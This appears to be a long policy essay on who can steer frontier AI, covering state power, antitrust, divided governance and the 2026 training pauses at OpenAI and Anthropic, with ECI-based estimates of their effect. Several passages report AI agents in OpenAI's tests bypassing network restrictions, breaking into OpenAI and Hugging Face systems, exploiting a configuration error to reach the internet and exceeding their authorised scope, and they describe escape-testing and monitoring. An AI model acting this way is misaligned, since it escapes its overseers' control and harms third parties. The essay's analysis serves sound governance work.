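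AI systems that did the research would have no such independence unless someone deliberately gave it to them. They would also cost less than human researchers, so competition would push companies to use them. A few executives could then set a project's aims without needing dozens of other people to go along. Boards, investors and regulators would know less, especially if AI systems also wrote the logs and incident reports. This may not happen soon, because automation can make each remaining researcher more productive and therefore more worth employing. A company could also assign some of its AI systems to audit the others.

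Automation would also make a company easier to seize. A government that took over an AI laboratory today would need the staff to keep working, but it could run an automated one with far less cooperation.

### The state as the real power

People who work in AI often imagine its future as a contest between companies in which governments play little part. Some join the company they trust most, hoping to help it win or to have influence when important decisions are made. The argument for state power starts with the question of what would happen if that company won.

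Suppose the most careful company builds the first superintelligent AI. A careless company could build a dangerous one a month later, so the careful company would have to stop everyone else on Earth from building one like it. AI safety writers call such a step a pivotal act. The company would have to overrule every government, including those with nuclear weapons, and there is little reason to think they would let it. Governments control armies, police and the courts that the company relies on to protect its property.

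The US government's decision in August 2025 to take a stake of about a tenth in the chipmaker Intel gives this some support. Bostrom had suggested that the United States might give up some of its options to commandeer or expropriate companies. Responding in *AI #132 Part 2*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would believe such a promise once AI was advancing rapidly. He thinks the Intel stake showed that Washington can suddenly break norms and take things, whatever it has promised before.

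*What Dario Wanted*, a personal newsletter post by pastormiles, describes a more direct case. According to the post, the US government approved turning some of Anthropic's models back on after 18 days, under new conditions that it had helped to write. This is thin evidence, but if the account is right, officials can already decide whether a leading company's models run.

The DT Next column *Why Are We at the Mercy of the World's Weirdest Men?* (2026) warns about AI companies by asking readers to imagine the start of the Cold War with the chief executives of Lockheed, Boeing and other arms companies in total control of the nuclear arsenal. But the United States bought its weapons from companies like these without letting the companies decide when to use them, which suggests that governments don't leave such power in private hands once they recognise it.

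The argument is strong about who would win a direct conflict but much weaker about who is steering now. A government that can seize a laboratory has a veto, but it might not use it until very late, and it could also seize the laboratory to race faster. Romero is probably right that technology is power, "but not more so than power itself". For now, though, American companies decide what to train next year because their government allows them to, and its unused power to overrule them doesn't change what they build.

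### From a few actors to control

Both answers assume that if few actors build AI, those actors control it. The leading companies do have this control as a group, but no single company has it, because each can veto only its own work.

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, which is nine months ahead of company C. If A stops alone, B reaches A's level three months later and then moves past it. If A and B both stop, nobody passes that level for 12 months. A company acting alone can therefore delay the frontier by roughly its lead over the next company, and a group can delay it by its lead over the best company outside the group. (In practice, the delay could be longer if the followers had been copying the leader, or shorter if they hired its staff and won its customers.)

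An agreement can achieve more than its members' separate efforts. In the example, B wouldn't delay the frontier at all by stopping alone, but if it stops along with A, the delay is nine months longer than A could achieve alone. Romero thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that China is far behind. If so, the two companies could delay the frontier by a useful amount, but only by acting together. Rhodes's fallback, an agreed pause, relies on this combined effect.

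One difficulty is that American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that courts could treat an agreement to slow development as restricting output or innovation under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, and directors also have duties to shareholders. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) notes that Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing laboratories could discuss joint limits. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), published in the *Washington Monthly*, dismisses the industry's call for an exemption as "a ruse".

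The legal obstacle looks real, but it is narrower than the companies' critics or defenders sometimes suggest. It doesn't prevent a company from slowing down on its own. Congress can also change the law, so the obstacle remains partly because the government chooses not to remove it.

### What a government would have to give up

The United States would take several risks by forcing its companies to slow down. Rhodes says that the economy now depends on AI's success, with trillions of dollars bet on it. A slowdown could reduce share prices and delay useful products, including medicines. It could also anger companies and investors who spent heavily to elect the president. Another fear is that China would take the lead. If that happened, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "Nothing else would matter".

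Other governments have less influence over frontier companies but still have something to lose by regulating them, because they may also need those companies to build data centres in their countries. The Irish Examiner's *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* observes that international AI summits began as attempts at joint oversight but are increasingly used to announce investments and data-centre deals. Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues point to a similar gap in 2023, when officials spoke of a turning point in human history but produced mostly voluntary commitments and non-binding codes.

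Governments are also limited by a lack of technical expertise. In testimony on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that closing the talent gap between governments and companies would take a long time, because investors' money lets companies pay far higher salaries. But he suggested regulating the companies more seriously as a first step, so he didn't think governments had to close the gap before acting.

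Governments have regulated new technologies before any catastrophe. *Silicon Sovereigns* discusses Britain's rules on in vitro fertilisation, which introduced licensing and banned experiments on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation. The reviewer warns that this was an easier case because the treatment's purpose and limits were unusually clear. British ministers also had no fear that a rival power would overtake the country by experimenting on older embryos. The example shows that a government can act early, but it is little evidence of whether one will when acting could mean falling behind a rival.

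### "Will not" and "cannot"

An outside observer can see that nobody has slowed down much, but not whether they are unwilling or unable to. A model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express, shows why. The players' choices depend on the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and their uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. In one of the model's four situations, both players race, and in another, both would prefer to pause but fear being cheated. If that fear keeps them racing, the two situations look the same from outside, and only a believable assurance against cheating would reveal the difference.

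Some arguments that companies can't steer AI rest on its unpredictability rather than on competition. IGCC's *Artificial intelligence and the governance vacuum* argues that governing a technology requires knowing what it is becoming, and that neither governments nor AI companies know this. Companies make their models larger and see what emerges. If that is right, it would be very hard to choose what AI becomes, but a company that can't predict what its next model will do can still decide when to train it.

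The way to separate the two explanations is to remove the supposed obstacle, or to look at what an actor does when the obstacle is small:

| The claim | Evidence for "cannot" | Evidence for "will not" |
|---|---|---|
| "Our rivals would overtake us" | A company slows down and its rivals soon pass it | A company with a long lead uses none of it for safety |
| "The law forbids us to agree" | Companies agree on limits once they have a waiver | They get a waiver and set no limits |
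| "China won't stop" | Beijing rejects a limit that both sides could check | Washington never proposes one |
| "We lack the expertise" | A government recruits hard and still can't inspect the models | It makes little effort to recruit |

Conditional promises would also help. A company that won't slow down only because its rivals won't should be willing to name the limits it would accept if they did. Antitrust lawyers might object if it made that offer directly to its competitors, but it can make the offer to Congress. Amodei's November proposals partly do this. According to Hot Air, they include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement (AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems) and a government power to block training as well as release. This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic simply doesn't want limits. Supporting a bill that delayed its own models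 more than its competitors' would be stronger evidence, because a company that wanted only to burden its rivals would oppose such a bill.

Washington is easier to judge because it has legal authority over the companies and has recently intervened in them. In September the president rejected a slowdown because he denied the danger and wanted to win. Rhodes's charge that Washington is unwilling to slow American companies fits the public evidence better than any claim that it is unable to. Whether slowing them would slow AI worldwide depends partly on Beijing.

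The companies are harder to judge because it is difficult to know whether they have slowed down. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, which makes any promise about its pace hard to check. Anthropic's six-week delay counts as restraint only if the training would otherwise have started on time, and outsiders can't see the schedule. Evaluators working inside the company could compare its plans with what it did. Karpf doubts that they would stay independent without government backing, but even evaluators without enforcement power could give the public better evidence than it has now.

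## The case that control is real but divided

Some people think nearly all control over AI is held in small shares. An evaluator who can report on a company but can't stop it has one such share. No company or government can set the whole course of AI development, but suppliers, regulators, courts, investors, insurers and customers can each influence part of it, and together they may have enough influence to change its direction.

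Divided control ended the harmful use of leaded petrol in cars, though no single body had authority over the world's fuel. In the 1970s, American clean-air law led carmakers to fit catalytic converters. Leaded petrol ruins these converters, so from 1974 regulators required many filling stations to sell unleaded petrol as well. Other countries followed one at a time. Algeria, the last to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021, nearly half a century after the American rule took effect.

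### Many institutions, no architect

Political scientists use the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping institutions with no clear hierarchy. Kal Raustiala and David Victor used it in a 2004 article about the rules on plant genes. Trade agreements pushed countries to grant property rights over new plant varieties, while a biodiversity treaty gave each country rights over the plants on its territory. No higher body decided which took precedence, and a government that disliked the rules in one institution could press for better ones in another.

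Matthijs Maas, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, applies this idea to AI in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) reviews the book and describes the patchwork of AI governance it covers. A UN expert group has met every year since 2017 to discuss autonomous weapons. UNESCO adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, the Council of Europe agreed a treaty in 2024, and a UN scientific panel on AI first met in July 2026. Military and civilian AI have mostly had separate forums, although companies now sell the same model for both. Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic quarrelled publicly because Amodei had asked the military not to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.

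Maas would keep the patchwork rather than replace it with a single institution, because he thinks overlapping bodies can try different rules and learn from one another. He rejects the assumption that AI's future is too speculative or too inevitable for anyone to make useful decisions now. He doubts that bans on AI techniques would work, partly because most techniques have both civilian and military uses. He finds limits on particular uses more promising, and he thinks a limit on AI in nuclear command and control is gaining support.

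Chesterman finds this optimistic. The UN estimated in 2024 that only the G7 members had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while a hundred states had joined none. Most of the global rules are also non-binding. When UN members adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, they committed to making their digital laws comply with human rights law, but only called on technology companies to respect those rights. Chesterman counts more than 400 uses of "we" in the book and no mention of an architect, and he complains that "we" hides the differences between the parties that would have to act. A few private companies decide what to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it.

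He thinks states have some power. US export controls have restricted access to the chips that frontier AI needs. But controls are a weak basis for steering if the next administration can drop them. In January 2025 the Biden administration also put controls on the trained parameters of some advanced models, and the next administration declined to enforce them.

Chesterman's main objection is that companies and states hold different kinds of power and may have little reason to use them for a common end. He suspects that "neither the builders nor anyone else is holding the plans". A dozen actors with different aims could greatly change the course of AI without any of them getting what it wanted, which would be influence but not steering. When leaded petrol was phased out, each change made the next one easier, because every car with a catalytic converter reduced demand for the old fuel. If control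 over AI is divided, something similar would be needed to direct the separate powers toward a common end.

### Three questions in place of a treaty

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, suggest that a shared set of questions could do this. They argue that people give control away, one delegation at a time, by arranging organisations so that nobody is in a position to refuse. They want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer these questions in public:

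1. Which people inside the organisation have the power to refuse, and who takes responsibility for an approval?
2. Which outsiders review its decisions, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What happens once AI systems build new ones too quickly for people to check them?

An acceptable answer includes a named person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that somebody has used or tested (or an admission that nobody has). On the third question, a laboratory would publish how long each generation of its systems took to build and how long an independent team took to review it. It would also commit to finishing certain checks before the next major step.

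A buyer needs to know who checked the system, who could have stopped it and who is responsible for the outcome. A hospital has to answer to its patients and a bank to its regulator, so neither can safely use AI for real decisions it can't yet defend. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect the first laboratory that answers these questions to be the first to sell, because its customers can defend buying from it. A laboratory will have to answer them, wherever it is based, if investment funds won't hold its shares, hospitals won't buy from it and governments won't license it until it does. Insurers could also make supervision a condition of cover. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that all this "needs no treaty".

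Three of the four work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they stand to benefit from demand for it. Their argument is still plausible for finished products, because a buyer who doesn't ask bears some of the loss when the system fails. They also admit that if buyers don't ask, openness harms the first laboratory to answer and brings it no benefit.

The argument is weaker when the danger arises before any sale. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity tests bypassed network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Customers had no purchase to refuse at that stage. They could have demanded tighter testing in earlier contracts with OpenAI, but only if they had foreseen the danger and cared about harm to others.

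Investors are better placed, since they deal with a laboratory before it has anything to sell. But Rosenbacke and colleagues elsewhere describe investors as part of the problem. They cite an estimate that Anthropic made deals for computing power worth up to $517 billion in eleven months, and say that investors who provide capital like this are betting on speed and won't let the companies slow down. Such investors might well ask for names and dates, which are easy to provide, but resist any power to delay a model.

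The paper does propose a check that applies before a sale. An independent supervisor inside each laboratory could stop the largest training runs, the release of very capable models, and any decision to let agents operate outside a sandbox (an isolated test environment). This would require a contract with each laboratory, and Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that such a contract is least binding when the stakes are highest. They also concede that lasting oversight of the most powerful systems will need legislation.

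Even a supervisor with the power to stop the tests might have acted too late at OpenAI, because nobody there had decided to let the agents out and the supervisor would first have had to recognise the danger. Engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. Buyers may be able to get answers about products without a treaty, but stopping a dangerous project inside a laboratory requires someone who can see what is happening there and, if the company resists, a law.

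### Control where people use AI

This gap would matter less if AI did nearly all of its harm after release. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for looking for AI's harms after release. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that could become superintelligent and act on its own.

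Their argument depends on the distance between an invention and its effects. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, divides it into four stages:

| Stage | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a method or capability | Large language models |
| Innovation | Companies turn it into products | An AI code editor |
| Early adoption | Individuals learn to use the products | People making simple apps with AI |
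| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and habits change | Software tailored closely to each user |

Each stage has its own speed limit. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but they may not use it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, report that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of users used them on any given day. Organisations can be slower still. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

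Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, so many people have a chance to intervene on the long route from laboratory to daily life. Doctors, for example, face malpractice suits, professional codes and rules on medical devices if they hand their decisions to a chatbot. On this view, the pace of development matters less, and policy should concentrate on deployment. Slow adoption also partly answers Collingridge's dilemma, because people can discover harms while it is still easy to change course.

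### How the argument looks in late 2026

The claim that better models don't quickly transform work has held up fairly well. Software is the hardest test, because programmers adopted AI so readily. In September 2026 Narayanan wrote that AI was producing nearly all the code at many companies, but that they still needed engineers. They were releasing software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users was unclear. In medicine, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital, was using more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, and employed 55 per cent more radiologists than in 2016.

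But the software case also weakens the claim that institutions have plenty of time. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan expects AI's large effects to take decades, but many programming teams switched to AI-written code within about a year. The benefits came well after adoption, but the harms may not take as long. Narayanan lists worse code, harder-to-maintain software, and burnout among the harms people are still discovering.

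A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *ai is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the rival view, in which AI systems soon automate most of the work of building better AI systems, the feedback quickly produces superintelligence, and superintelligence transforms the world shortly afterwards. Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss this view, partly because many well-informed people take it seriously. The LessWrong critic's objection is sound, because both views allow for a period in which not much changes, so observations of how offices and hospitals use AI in 2026 can't settle which is right.

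The premise that risks arise at deployment is harder to defend, because OpenAI's agents did their damage in training and testing. Giving an agent tools and a route to the internet could be called deployment, but it involved none of the delays that give hospitals and regulators time to react. Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote in 2025 that keeping AI under control without alignment (getting its goals to match what people intend) didn't "even seem particularly hard". One failure doesn't refute this, because better isolation might have contained the agents, but it does show that a leading laboratory hadn't yet achieved such control.

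Narayanan has also become more cautious about recursive self-improvement. In 2025 he and Kapoor said their framework would still hold if it happened, because the main limits on AI's power lie outside the systems and a better technical design wouldn't remove them. They conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as his example.

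By September he was saying that people could lose their collective control over AI at the full version, a closed loop without human oversight. He still expected people to keep the tasks that are hardest to specify, which would leave them enough chances to oversee the process. But he thought the closed loop was a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a model uses. Such a loop would run inside a laboratory, so this is a large concession from someone who had told policymakers to concentrate on deployment.

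### Steering a bus that nobody can stop

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei wrote that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He called the progress of the technology inexorable, but thought people could change the order in which they build things, the applications they choose and how they introduce them to society.

His main example was interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would reliably reveal a model's faults, including any tendency to deceive, and expected it within five to ten years. But he also thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Even if the scan took only five years and those systems didn't arrive until 2027, it would come about three years after the systems for which it was most needed.

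Amodei saw the problem, and argued that export controls on chips could give democracies a lead of one or two years over China, part of which they could use for interpretability. Even if they used all of a two-year lead, they would still be a year short by these estimates. (Anthropic had set itself a faster target of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.) In this case, steering AI development meant slowing it down, which Amodei was openly asking for by September 2026.

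Other changes of direction don't need extra time. Amodei mentions that lenders must be able to explain their mortgage decisions, which stops them from using models that nobody can interpret. Anthropic planned to make interpretability a selling point in industries that value explanations. A rule for lenders can therefore reward a developer for making its models easier to understand, without limiting how fast it works. Divided control works best in cases like this, where the legislature, the lender and the developer all push toward interpretable models for their own reasons.

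When the better direction takes longer, competitors can exploit the delay like any other. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, every precaution lowers a team's score, whether the team describes it as slowing down or changing course. Some choices of direction also largely determine speed. A company that keeps people in charge of its AI research may be giving up the fastest route to its next system. Narayanan considers the closed loop a more tractable target for regulation than computing power, but a company that expects the loop to put it ahead has as much reason to resist that regulation as to resist a limit on the speed of development.

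## Can the leading companies slow themselves down?

Until 2026, arguments about whether an AI company could hold back relied mostly on predictions. That year OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their work, although no law required it and their rivals hadn't all agreed to do the same. We can now ask what they gave up and whether frontier AI advanced more slowly as a result.

### What stopped and what went on

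The longest delay of the year was to the release of Claude Mythos, then Anthropic's most capable model, which the company held back from February to June. Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter post otherwise scornful of Anthropic's restraint. A company can keep using an unreleased model to help build the next one, so a delay like this costs it revenue but doesn't necessarily slow its research.

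OpenAI's pauses affected training. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let the work resume one piece at a time. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. (In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns rewards.) OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, partly to test the new safeguards.

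OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Meanwhile, it had slowed work on GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, because the model might be capable of serious cyberattacks. OpenAI's own safety framework required the slowdown, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown.

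OpenAI's new monitoring continued to use computing power after the pauses ended. The company estimated that it takes roughly 20 per cent as much as the monitored models use. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This lets some employees stop individual runs, but it doesn't give them a veto over the company's plans.

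Anthropic at first saw no need to follow OpenAI. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might warrant such a pause. Twelve days later, in a post on its alignment and security work, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks, while other training continued. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these temporary changes were a good first step, but that the industry needed predictable pacing that outsiders could verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

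On 12 September Amodei published his first essay on pacing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to match Anthropic's offer to admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". None of these statements stopped a training run. Three days later Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns.

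OpenAI's widest pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped the affected run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments and fixed the flaws they found. The public learned of the restart three weeks later, on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported.

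During the pause, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Dropping a planned release is a larger concession than an 11-day pause, though OpenAI kept selling the earlier Astra.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work wasn't ready. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*), whereas OpenAI's pauses had followed one. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that make models more capable, to alignment, security and related work, and it was moving more than 100 others. It had also begun to train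 and run its most sensitive models on restricted computing clusters, to make them harder to steal.

Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its existing models stayed on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It had released updated versions of its two most advanced models on 9 November, so customers had little reason to notice the pause. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable.

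The companies made all these decisions themselves, and they also decided when to start again.

### Did the frontier move more slowly?

Epoch AI, a research organisation, follows the frontier with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for each model that combines its results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. A simple average wouldn't work, because different models have taken different tests, and old tests become useless once every new model gets nearly everything right. Epoch instead estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. If a model has capability C and a benchmark has difficulty D, the model's expected score is:

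score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here e is a constant of about 2.718, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability (C) equals the benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50 per cent, and the further its capability is above that level, the closer its score gets to 100. The units are arbitrary because only the gap between C and D affects the result. Epoch set them by giving two models fixed scores, including 150 for GPT-5.

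Since 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year. That makes it possible to translate the delays into points, on the generous assumption that a company makes no progress at all while it waits:

| Delay | Length | Progress forgone, in ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | About 0.4 |
| OpenAI's summer pause in reinforcement learning | 2 weeks | 0.5 to 0.6 |
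| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | 6 weeks | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Anthropic's hold on Mythos | About 4 months | 4.7 to 5 |

Epoch recalculates the scores as it adds data, so an old model's score can change. It put o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, at 142.3 in one edition and 142.7 in a later one. That revision is as large as the effect of the September pause. Six weeks of progress is about four times larger but would still be hard to detect, because the best score jumps when companies release models, and ordinary release dates vary by weeks.

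The index showed no slowdown up to September. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the top score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year. But OpenAI was already testing Astra by early August, so Astra's score is poor evidence of how the summer's pauses affected progress. Anthropic's delay can't have affected the index yet, because a model that began pretraining in November wouldn't have been ready to score by early December.

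A delay that lowers one company's scores may still leave the frontier unchanged, because the frontier is the best score of any company. Suppose Anthropic's next model would have scored three points above the best rival model, but its release is delayed by six weeks. If no rival releases a better model in that time, the top score is three points lower for those six weeks than it would have been. If Anthropic's model would have scored below the best rival model, the delay doesn't change the top score. OpenAI had the top ECI score in September, so Anthropic's delay affects the frontier only if its next model would have taken the lead.

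Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI. By his figures, a leading company that stopped completely could hold the frontier back by a few months at most. If all the American companies stopped together, they could hold it back by six to 12 months, or roughly 7 to 15 points on the index. The index would show a change of that size if it lasted, but not what caused it, since a shortage of chips or a run of failed ideas could also flatten the line.

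### Smaller than six weeks

The six-week figure probably overstates how much time Anthropic's delay gained. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and thinks the group's forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small partly because Anthropic continued its other research. Its researchers will have better methods in January than they had in November, so the later run should produce a better model than the earlier one would have.

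Lifland expects the 14-day wait to cause more delay than the other concession, although it sounds smaller. The wait applies again each time a model advances the frontier, and it interrupts the process by which each model helps build the next. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI increasingly does AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. These estimates come from a speculative model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland favours a full pause, so the exact numbers deserve little trust. The comparison is more persuasive, because a short delay at every step can add up to more than a longer one that happens once.

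Anthropic is also speeding up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. A company can slow down compared with its own plans and still be going faster than before. If Anthropic kept up that speed for a year but lost six whole weeks, it would still make almost 1.8 times as much progress as in a year at the old speed.

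Karpf and Lambert, among others, doubt whether outsiders can verify a delay at all. Tech Trenches shares that doubt, but mentions better evidence than the essay. On 26 October, in the document that offered its shares to the public, Anthropic had already disclosed a decision to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". Because a false statement to investors carries legal risk, even this hostile writer believes that some delay occurred. The filing doesn't establish how long the model would otherwise have taken, or whether it would have led the field.

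### Leading by example

All these estimates leave out imitation, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top" and considers the main way that Anthropic changes the industry. He says that when candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

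The promise to admit evaluators is a good example, since OpenAI matched it almost at once. But the companies seem not to have fully kept it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that they are letting evaluators in without the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Admitting evaluators is also a smaller sacrifice than delaying, because a rival that copies a delay gives up some of its market position. Amodei's experience with recruits is therefore weak evidence that rivals would copy a delay.

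Amodei also admits that a company has the most influence on the others when it is ahead, but that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz complains that this creates two races at once, one towards better safety practices and another towards superintelligence, and he thinks even the best practices so far are badly inadequate. Any slowdown from imitation therefore has to be weighed against the acceleration from Anthropic competing at all, and nobody has measured either.

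### A promise withdrawn

Anthropic once promised more than it now does. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company sorted models by how dangerous they were and committed to stronger safeguards at each level. If it couldn't implement the safeguards immediately, it had to use an interim solution, such as deliberately weakening the model or postponing its release, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic had also committed to pausing training if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities.

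In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the race model, in which a leader can be only as cautious as its lead allows. The condition also makes any promise to pause much harder to enforce, because Anthropic itself judges how large its lead is.

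The old promise had been tested once, on a small scale. In February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help someone make biological weapons. Amodei was completing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion, and rivals were preparing their own releases. He still ordered more tests. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. He called the decision "painful", according to Infobae.

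Anthropic delayed far more in 2026 than it had under its earlier, stricter policy, but this doesn't show that written promises are unimportant. A promise matters most when a company would rather not keep it, and Anthropic chose the Mythos hold and the November delay when its leaders thought the company could bear the consequences. Under the revised policy, they have a reason to decide against a delay when a rival is close, which is also when the temptation to skip precautions is greatest.

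### Shareholders

Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most on record for an initial public offering. Critics reasonably expect this to make restraint harder. As Tech Trenches notes, the company itself warned investors in its filing that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and cost it revenue.

The market's first reaction gave no sign of this. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day Amodei announced the delay. But the stock was joining a set of widely followed share indexes that evening, and funds that track those indexes had to buy it, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay. Investors may also have known about the delay for a month from the filing. Anthropic was still selling its current models, so it hadn't yet lost any customers over the delay. A harder test would come if a competitor released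 a better model while Anthropic was waiting, and Anthropic's customers began to leave.

### "Both infeasible and undesirable"

Amodei supports a slowdown but not a halt. In his November essay he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states mustn't build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. He adds, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

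All three are reasons for not wanting to stop. The first also implies that some countries would carry on, which supports the claim that a worldwide halt is infeasible, but none is a reason to think that Anthropic cannot stop its own work. He assumed it could when he promised to stop if he changed his mind. For a single company, then, the claim is about whether stopping would do any good, and it is at least as much a case of "will not" as of "cannot".

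Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. The answer would show whether his real objection is that others won't join, or whether his case rests on the benefits of AI and his confidence in building it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that confidence in the essay. Lifland rejects it. He thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so he wants companies to pause their AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate a common limit.

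This disagreement matters more than the one over six weeks. A lead of six to 12 months might give the companies enough time to develop safe methods if the work takes a year or two, but not if it takes many years, however willing they are to slow down.

### Who inside a company could order a stop

Chief executives announced the restraint of 2026 and can also reverse it. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a body above management that is meant to put the company's public purpose ahead of profit. OpenAI's was the first to face a serious test.

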